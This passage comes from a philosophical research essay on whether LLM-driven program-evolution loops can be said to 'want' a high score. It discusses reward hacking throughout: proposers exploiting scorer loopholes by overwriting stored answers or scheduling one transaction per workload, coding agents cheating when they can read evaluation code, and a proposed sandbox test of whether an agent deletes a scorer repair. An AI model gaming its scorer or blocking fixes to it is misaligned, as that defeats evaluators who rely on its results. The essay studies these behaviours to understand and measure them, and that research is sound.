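A proposer that understands the task better can also make the loop worse at finding high scores. Suppose a model notices that the transaction scorer never counts transactions, but returns a complete schedule anyway. The loop then ends with a score of about 4,300 instead of the 21,277 it could have reached.

Whether this happens depends on how consistently the model declines. Let *s* be the chance that a proposal contains the exploit by mistake, *r* the chance that the model recognises the loophole, and *d* the chance that it then declines to use it. The chance of an exploit per proposal is roughly

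*s* + *r*(1 − *d*)

Suppose a weak model never recognises the loophole but stumbles into it once in 1,000 proposals. A run of 200 independent proposals then has an 18 per cent chance of containing an exploit. A stronger model stumbles into it only once in 10,000 proposals, but recognises it in one proposal out of 50. The chance of an exploit in the run is then 6 per cent if the model declines to use the loophole 99 times in 100, and 34 per cent if it declines 90 times in 100. Because a single exploit is enough for selection to act on, the stronger model in this example is safer only if it declines more than about 95.5 per cent of the time.

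*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* assumes a high *d* when it recommends reasoning models as proposers, but the project has no measurements to support this assumption. The researchers had planned to try a second proposer, Google's gemma4:31b, but OpenEvolve couldn't read its edits, so all four runs in that experiment used the same Qwen model. Stating the rule in the prompt may matter as much as choosing a more scrupulous model, because a model can't knowingly respect a rule it hasn't recognised.

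If the proposer sometimes declines to exploit the scorer, the loop lacks Okasha's unity of purpose, because selection still favours a high score. We could describe the two parts separately, by saying that selection keeps the highest score and estimating how often the proposer declines. This is more informative than following Wilson's treatment of the plant and saying that the loop wants a high score but tolerates its proposer's refusals, since that description would fit a run whether or not it exploited the scorer.

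### Evolved programs that are themselves searches

So far the evolved program has seemed the weakest candidate for having the goal, because a scheduler or a list of coordinates has no obvious goal. In AlphaEvolve's *search mode*, however, each evolved program, called an "improver", receives the best construction so far and a fixed time in which to improve it. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for all the problems where they wanted a good construction and didn't need to understand the program that found it. Improvers that explore widely may do well at the start of a run, while those that make small, specialised refinements may take over near the end. The final construction often comes from several improvers run in sequence.

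According to Wilson, Okasha bases talk of agents in biology on one or more of three facts: goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses to the environment, and adaptations. A fixed list of 26 circles has at most adaptations, because selection produced it. A typical improver has all three. It compares packings and keeps the better one, and it takes different steps from different starting layouts. If someone moved three circles out of place halfway through, it might well recover. Knowing what it is trying to increase is often enough to predict its result.

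However, the improver is trying to increase a quantity computed by its own code, which need not be the score. In the circle task, this might be the sum of the radii minus a penalty for overlaps. If an engineer changed the scorer to reward equal circles, an existing improver would go on increasing the old quantity until selection replaced it. So it would be more accurate to say that the improver wants large radii than that it wants a high score. An exploit, by contrast, can get a high score without searching for anything, for example by overwriting the scorer's stored answer.

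An improver's goal can also be narrower than its results suggest. An improver that appears late in a run might move each circle by no more than a thousandth. This could raise a packing's score from 2.6358 to 2.6359, but it would do little for a random layout. An observer who said that the program wanted the best possible packing would wrongly expect it to do well from a random start. Some improvers may not need to search at all. If the score measures the quality of the result and not the size of the improvement, a program that starts from the record construction and returns it unchanged will tie the record.

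It therefore makes more sense to attribute a goal to a search program than to the loop, because the program's objective is written in its code and it responds to obstacles within a single run. But one program can't explain the loop's final result when that result came from a chain of programs, each improving on the previous one's output. The archive and the selection rule put the chain together, and it can reach the final construction even if none of its programs could produce it from scratch.

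### An experiment to separate the bearers

In an ordinary run, all four candidates appear to pursue the same quantity, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to give each a different one. In the circle task, the designer's prompt could ask for the largest sum of radii. The numbers shown beside earlier programs, labelled only as scores, would be the total area the circles cover. The selection rule would use the smallest circle's radius. These measures favour different packings. Covering the most area requires a few large circles with small ones in the gaps, while maximising the smallest radius requires 26 equal circles.

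| Possible bearer | What to examine | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer, seeking the score | Edits to a fixed set of parents, with scores shown or hidden | Area increases only when scores are shown |
| Proposer, adopting the designer's goal | The same edits | The sum of radii increases whether or not scores are shown |
| Loop | Winners of full runs, compared with runs that select at random | Circles become more equal in size |
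| Evolved program | Finished programs started from new layouts, outside the loop | The program consistently increases one quantity |

The results could easily be mixed. The proposer might follow the prompt while selection favours equal circles, and the finished programs might increase whatever their code computes. Then "it wants a high score" would describe only the loop, and only in the sense that selection keeps high-scoring programs. The designer's goal needs no test here because the researchers chose it.

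A second experiment would test whether a coding agent exploits a known loophole in its scorer. Researchers would draw proposals from the same legitimate parent programs under four conditions, with scores shown or hidden and with or without an instruction to respect the purpose of the task. Hiding the scores would also require blocking access to the evaluation code. This could make the agent's programs worse in other ways, so researchers should compare exploits only among programs that run. If hiding the scores reduces exploits, the proposer was probably using the scores to find the loophole. If the instruction reduces them, the proposer will give up points for the sake of the task. If neither makes a difference, most of the exploits are probably mistakes.

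The Vesper results suggest this is affordable. If 8 per cent of proposals are exploits, about 550 proposals per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 4 per cent. At the study's cost of $391 for an average of 338 programs, that is roughly $640 per condition. People who don't know which condition each program came from should check the flagged programs and a sample of the rest, because an inspector that misses subtler exploits could make an instruction look more effective than it is.

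## What does successful prediction entitle us to conclude?

Suppose an observer says that a search loop wants a high score, and forecasts based on this are accurate. The observer might draw any of four conclusions, listed from weakest to strongest. Each conclusion after the first needs evidence that the previous one does not.

| Conclusion | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | "It wants a high score" is a quick and handy way to talk about the loop | People who use the phrase spot problems or explain results faster |
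| Real regularity | The loop's behaviour follows the score even when conditions change | Forecasts made in advance come true after someone changes the scorer or the prompt |
| Inner representation | Something inside the system stands for the goal and helps to cause the behaviour | Researchers find it and alter it, and the behaviour changes as predicted |
| Pursuit outside the task | The system would also act for the sake of the score in other ways, such as protecting itself or its scorer | The system gets the chance to do so and takes it more often than accidents would explain |

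### From shorthand to regularity

The intentional stance can be useful even for things that plainly have no goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett recalls an electrician who told him how to protect a water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The remedy was to give it a better, more obvious path. Someone can follow this advice and install the right conductor without believing that lightning has desires.

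Engineers use a similar shorthand when they imagine a search loop as an opponent. This can help them find a weak scorer even if it leads them to predict the loop's next step badly.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives an exact test of whether data contain a pattern. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, which lists every data point, even if nobody has thought of that description. For example, the bit map of a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of five evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter description will do, with a list of exceptions if some dots have the wrong colour. A pattern can be real despite a lot of noise. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits to identify them, which still leaves a saving, but there is no saving if half are wrong.

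The record of the 120 transaction runs passes this test. Recording whether each run ended in an exploit takes 120 bits at one bit per run, whereas identifying the three that did takes about 18. But the record is compressible because exploits were rare, and an observer who expected the loop to take any available points would have predicted that they were common. The pattern is real, but it doesn't support the idea that the loop wants a high score.

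A regularity can support forecasts under changed conditions only if it holds when the details differ. Dennett imagines Martians who use physics alone to predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements and sounds could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

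Search loops do have a regularity of this kind. If an engineer changes the circle scorer to return the smallest radius instead of the sum of the radii, selection will start to favour programs that make the circles equal, whatever method those programs use. An observer can predict this before the change and make similar predictions for any other number the scorer might return. But these predictions only cover which programs the loop keeps, and most of the failed forecasts in the transaction and CacheCraft runs were about which programs the proposer would write.

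### How much does a thermostat want?

A regularity this simple doesn't tell us much about what the loop wants. Dennett makes the point with a thermostat, whose control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to other devices. Nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat, so we should say at most that it believes something is too F and acts to make it less F, not that it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer.

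Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It can also choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and it makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about heat. Dennett finds no point at which real belief begins, only differences of degree, although the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous.

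A search loop is close to the simple thermostat, because its selection rule is no more specific to circles than the thermostat's switch is to heat. An engineer can replace the circle scorer and its prompt with ones for cloud schedules and leave the rule unchanged. "It wants well-packed circles" therefore attributes too much to the loop. The language model has a far richer connection to the subject, since it responds quite differently to questions about circles and questions about schedules. Those differences are evidence of what the model knows, but a model could know all of it without caring about the score.

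### Can we describe anything as maximising something?

If observers are free to choose any goal, they can describe every system as a perfect agent, even Dennett's lectern, whose goal could be to stay where it is. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) state this objection mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They model a system as a process that receives sensor readings and produces actions, possibly at random. To ascribe beliefs and a goal to the system, an observer describes an imaginary environment, called a *teleo-environment*, that returns a sensor reading after each action and also produces a success signal the system cannot see. The ascription is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

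Every system has at least one permissible ascription. For example, if success is impossible in the imaginary environment, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal. The researchers prove that a goal can make a system's behaviour the *only* optimal one if the system is deterministic, and not otherwise. For a deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment where success becomes impossible as soon as the system departs from its actual behaviour. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well.

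This result has very little to do with wanting. A language model normally samples its tokens at random, so no goal of this kind singles out the search loop's behaviour. Such a goal does exist if an engineer fixes the random seeds so that every rerun is identical, even though the proposer, the scorer and the selection rule haven't changed.

The usual answer to the objection is to require observers to name the goal before the run, which rules out "it wanted to do exactly what it did". *Real Patterns* helps explain why that goal is worthless. Describing a 900-dot picture by the single letter F saves nothing over the bit map, because a scheme with a name for every possible picture of that size needs names up to 900 bits long. A goal made to fit one run saves nothing either, because stating it requires stating everything that happened in the run.

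Millhouse (2021) proposes a related standard, by which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the system has that pattern. "It wants a high score" does well by this standard, since a few lines of code can extract the scores from a log and check whether the best one rises. The made-to-fit goal does poorly, because the program would have to contain the log.

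Specifying an agent's goal doesn't determine its beliefs, however, and McGregor and colleagues give an example of how much those beliefs can still vary. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move, which puts it in situation X. Otherwise it fails and ends up in situation Y, and it can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. An agent that cares only about succeeding at least once should choose B, because if it is in X it has nothing left to gain.

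An observer who sees the agent choose B could say that the agent believes it is in Y, or that it thinks X is nine times as likely but has no use for a second success. Similarly, if the loop leaves a loophole unused, an observer could say that the loop didn't know about it or that the loop didn't want it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which permissible ascription is better, and suspect that the answer may lie in limits on what an agent can remember or compute.

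### A goal that someone has already written down

In a search loop, the score exists as code before the first proposal, so the observer can't adjust the goal to fit the results. This makes ascribing a goal to the loop better founded than most ascriptions to animals, whose goals we have to infer from what they do. But an observer who has the code can also predict what the loop will keep without mentioning a goal, which suggests that the ascription is redundant.

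*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test it calls the *unity condition*. It considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory cues. Perhaps no chemical or physiological explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. If so, saying that the animal wants food unifies them in a way the mechanisms don't, and may allow predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A simple thermostat has no such variety of behaviour, and a single switch explains everything that its supposed desire for warmth explains.

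By this standard, describing selection as a desire for a high score is redundant, because a rule for comparing numbers covers every case. Dennett's example of the Martians does not change this. The Martians miss a pattern because they track individual particles and never describe the order for shares in general terms, whereas "the loop favours programs with higher scores" is already a general description. It applies to any hardware and any style of program, and it is about as short as "it wants a high score".

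Attributing the desire to the *proposer* might not be redundant. Reporting a false length for a list, overwriting a stored answer and misreporting the price of a network are different tricks. If one disposition in the language model produced them all, saying that the model wants a high score would give them a common explanation that the selection rule doesn't provide. Exploit rates on unrelated tasks should then rise and fall together when researchers change the model or the prompt, even among models that program equally well. If the exploits are separate accidents, a model that often drops a slice from a line of code need not be more likely to tamper with a stored answer. The audit of 600 runs and its repeat tried only two proposers on the tasks with loopholes, which is too few to tell.

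### Does the goal have to be inside?

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and voluminously. On this view, a system needs nothing beyond this kind of predictability to have a goal. A search loop would have one only in the limited sense that a thermostat does, because "it wants a high score" gives much the same prediction each time.

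Fodor demands more than successful prediction. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, describes Fodor's position as the view that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help cause behaviour. One of Fodor's arguments is that an agent making a considered choice has to work out what each available action would lead to, rank the outcomes and choose. It can't do this unless something inside it represents the actions, or in Fodor's words, "No representations, no computations." Dennett (1978) sets out and criticises this argument in *Brainstorms*.

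Dennett replies that this draws too sharp a line between computing and merely reacting. A diving bell settles at its equilibrium depth through smaller and smaller corrections, and presumably computes nothing. A fish keeping to its proper depth is not obviously doing a completely different kind of thing.

His best-known counterexample is a chess program. The designer of a rival program said of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. The program contained many levels of explicit representation, but none included anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the rest of the computation. So attributing a belief to a system can let us predict its behaviour well even when nothing inside the system corresponds to that belief.

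Fodor could answer that the program's other representations must have combined to bring the queen out. Dennett can accept this, since he allows that thinking may require representations of some kind. He denies only that each belief we ascribe needs its own representation. He points out that most adults believe zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though they had probably never formed the thought before he mentioned it.

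*Real Patterns* also explains how behaviour can follow a rule that nothing represents. Selection preserves regularities that make a design good, and a system need not represent them, just as a bird's wing does not represent the principles of aerodynamics. The winners of a circle-packing search might all use their full time allowance because programs that stopped early scored lower and dropped out of the archive. An observer who assumed that the winners wanted a high score would predict this correctly, even though nothing in their code represents a reason to continue.

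When McGregor and colleagues ascribe a belief to a system, they mean only that it behaves consistently with the belief, not that it reasons with it. They note that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both describe the same number of biscuits. The form of a belief matters when explaining an agent's errors and delays.

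The way a goal is described could also matter for a proposer. In the transaction task, a program scores higher exactly when its total running time is shorter, but a language model might still write different programs depending on which one the prompt asks for. Researchers could test this by keeping the scorer fixed and changing only the prompt's wording. If the programs differed, an observer would have to know how the model represents the goal, as well as which outcome counts as success, to predict them.

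### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation although only one of them was intelligent, so good predictions of a system's behaviour can't even establish that it is intelligent.

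Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and produces the next line. We could predict its replies quite well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but he concludes that the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

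*Brainstorms* takes the opposite view of a similar pair. Dennett imagines a robot, Ruth, whose internal processes perfectly model those of a woman, Mary. A second robot, Sally, runs an equivalent program that works differently inside. Sally might take longer than Mary to respond and make different errors, but ascribing Mary's beliefs to Sally predicts Sally's actions just as well. Dennett concludes that Sally has those beliefs too.

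Search loops are a less far-fetched example of two different processes that behave alike. We would predict almost the same results from a search that pursues a high rank as from one that keeps the best of many guesses. To tell them apart, an observer would have to find out how the programs were written and chosen.

An argument in *True Believers* can be used to answer Block, though the paper doesn't mention him. As designers add inputs or kinds of behaviour to a system, the number of cases it has to handle grows explosively. If each word in a remark could be any of ten, a 100-word remark would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A brain can't store a reply to each version, so it must have a compact way of generating replies. Dennett thinks the most promising hypothesis is that it uses an internal system resembling a language, partly because nobody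 has described a plausible alternative in any detail, but he doesn't regard this as proved.

This doesn't refute Block, who is concerned with what is possible in principle, not what anyone could build. *Behaviorism and psychologism* challenges him more directly, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine doesn't behave like an intelligent speaker after all.

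The argument from explosive growth gives us a reason to infer inner structure from versatile behaviour, but little reason to infer an inner goal in a search loop. The loop needs only a single comparison to keep the higher of two scores, however many different programs it has to compare. The proposer's versatility does require elaborate internal structure, but it shows only that the model can write many kinds of program, and a model could do that without wanting points.

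### Looking for the goal

The loop's controlling code stores the score as a number and contains a rule that favours larger numbers, so it is easy to confirm that the code represents the score. The code arguably meets Fodor's requirement that a representation of the rule be among the causes of the behaviour. But we know what the code contains from reading it, and would know this even if every forecast had failed. It remains uncertain whether the language model contains something that stands for a high score and steers it towards exploits.

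In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that looking inside a model would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks for a meaningful test, the classifier did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

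That is a lot to conclude from this experiment. Swapping internal units in a network with several layers can reorder the weights that the classifier reads without changing what the network does. Even if the task can't be found in the raw weights, it might still be found in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Researchers could look in the proposer for a pattern of activations that appears when the prompt shows scores, then suppress it and count exploits. If exploits became rarer on many unrelated tasks while programs that don't use exploits stayed as good as before, that would be decent evidence that the model represents the goal. Dennett's review of Fodor gives a reason to try this even if Fodor's realism is wrong. Geneticists learned a great deal by assuming that Mendel's genes were definite pieces of DNA, and they might never have discovered where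 that assumption was wrong if they hadn't pursued it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to measure goals from behaviour, starting with MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse and cheese. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it steps, the researcher's setup of the model determines whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole. Even when a mouse heads straight for some cheese, it might want that particular piece, any cheese, or only to keep another mouse from eating it. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

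An experiment can answer some questions about what a search loop "wants." If an engineer replaces the scorer and rescores the archive, selection follows the new scores, so the loop has no lasting preference for the old ones. Other questions may have no answer, such as whether "it wants the highest possible score" or "it wants to beat the other programs in the archive" is the right description. Both predict the same choice whenever selection compares two programs.

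Dennett accepts a more troubling form of this uncertainty. In *Real Patterns*, two observers, Brown and Jones, use different accounts of a woman's beliefs to predict her actions. Each treats some of her actions as noise, and over the years their predictions are equally accurate. They may still predict different outcomes for one of the most important decisions of her life. Even if Brown predicts that decision correctly, his account need not be better overall, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs she really has.

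He nevertheless insists that although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, how well it works is an objective matter. This seems right for search loops, since anyone who grades the same recorded forecasts will get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard don't seem to disagree, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful as long as researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

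### Would the system protect itself or its scorer?

Finding a goal inside a system doesn't tell us how widely the system will pursue it. A chess computer can contain an explicit representation of checkmate and calculate many moves ahead to reach it, yet do nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the machine. It chooses only among chess moves and considers only their consequences on the board. An evolved circle-packing program can likewise contain the quantity it optimizes and do nothing to prevent its own deletion.

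A long record of successful forecasts doesn't entitle us to conclude how a system would behave outside its task if the forecasts all concern behaviour within it. Suppose an observer has correctly predicted 1,000 runs in which candidates could do nothing except return a packing. None of these runs offered a chance to resist being shut down, so a system that would resist and one that wouldn't could both have produced this record, and it favours neither hypothesis.

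A system can also protect itself without any inner goal. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evolved to evade a test without representing it. Selection can produce protective behaviour whenever it helps variants persist. In a search loop, a program that happened to block its own removal from the archive could survive with a poor score. But a program that prevented a future repair to the scorer would normally gain nothing, because selection uses each program's current score.

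An agent that wanted the highest number should defend a faulty scorer against repair, but it would have no objection to tampering with the scorer. The program that overwrote the scorer's stored answer came closer to acting outside its task than most exploits do. But overwriting the answer raised the program's score, so ordinary selection is enough to explain why it survived.

To test whether a coding agent pursues a high score outside its task, researchers could let it propose programs in a sandbox with two scheduled updates. One would close a loophole in the scorer after the current cycle, and the other would change the date format in the logs. Deleting either update would not affect the current score. If the agent deleted the scorer update much more often than the log update, carelessness would be a poor explanation. If it deleted the scorer update in 3 per cent of proposals and the log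 update in 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 770 proposals with each update to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The agent might also delete the repair because it looked like a mistake. To check for this, the researchers could add a third update, similar in length and style, that fixes a bug that had unfairly lowered scores. An agent that wanted high scores in future cycles should delete the repair that closes the loophole and keep the one that fixes the bug.

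### What an exploit is evidence for

In the worst of the transaction runs, 69 programs got high scores by scheduling one transaction per workload. Saying that the loop had discovered how to get points without doing the work would have been useful shorthand, because an engineer would have understood from it what was wrong with the scorer and why the results were worthless.

The run also fits the regularity that selection favours higher scores, since the exploit displaced the legitimate schedulers. A stronger test would be to change the conditions: the engineer would repair the scorer, rescore the archive and see whether the loop went on to improve the repaired score. If it did, that would support the forecast that selection favours whatever the scorer rewards, but not the forecast that the loop will find the next loophole. Finding one depends on the proposer, and that forecast failed in most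 of the audited runs.

An exploit by itself is very weak evidence of an inner goal, because random edits produce exploits too. The runs with gpt-5.2-codex are more suggestive. That model produced many exploits when it could open files and run evaluations, perhaps because it used what it learned about the scoring. But a model could respond to information about one scorer without having a general goal of scoring highly, and the coding agents in EvilGenie rarely cheated when the tests were sound.

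None of these exploits shows that a system would protect itself or its scorer. Each raised a program's score during the search, which is what the selection rule rewards. Engineers have since repaired several of the scorers, and no engineer reported resistance. That is only weak evidence that the systems would never resist, because the proposer in a standard loop cannot interfere with a repair made between runs.
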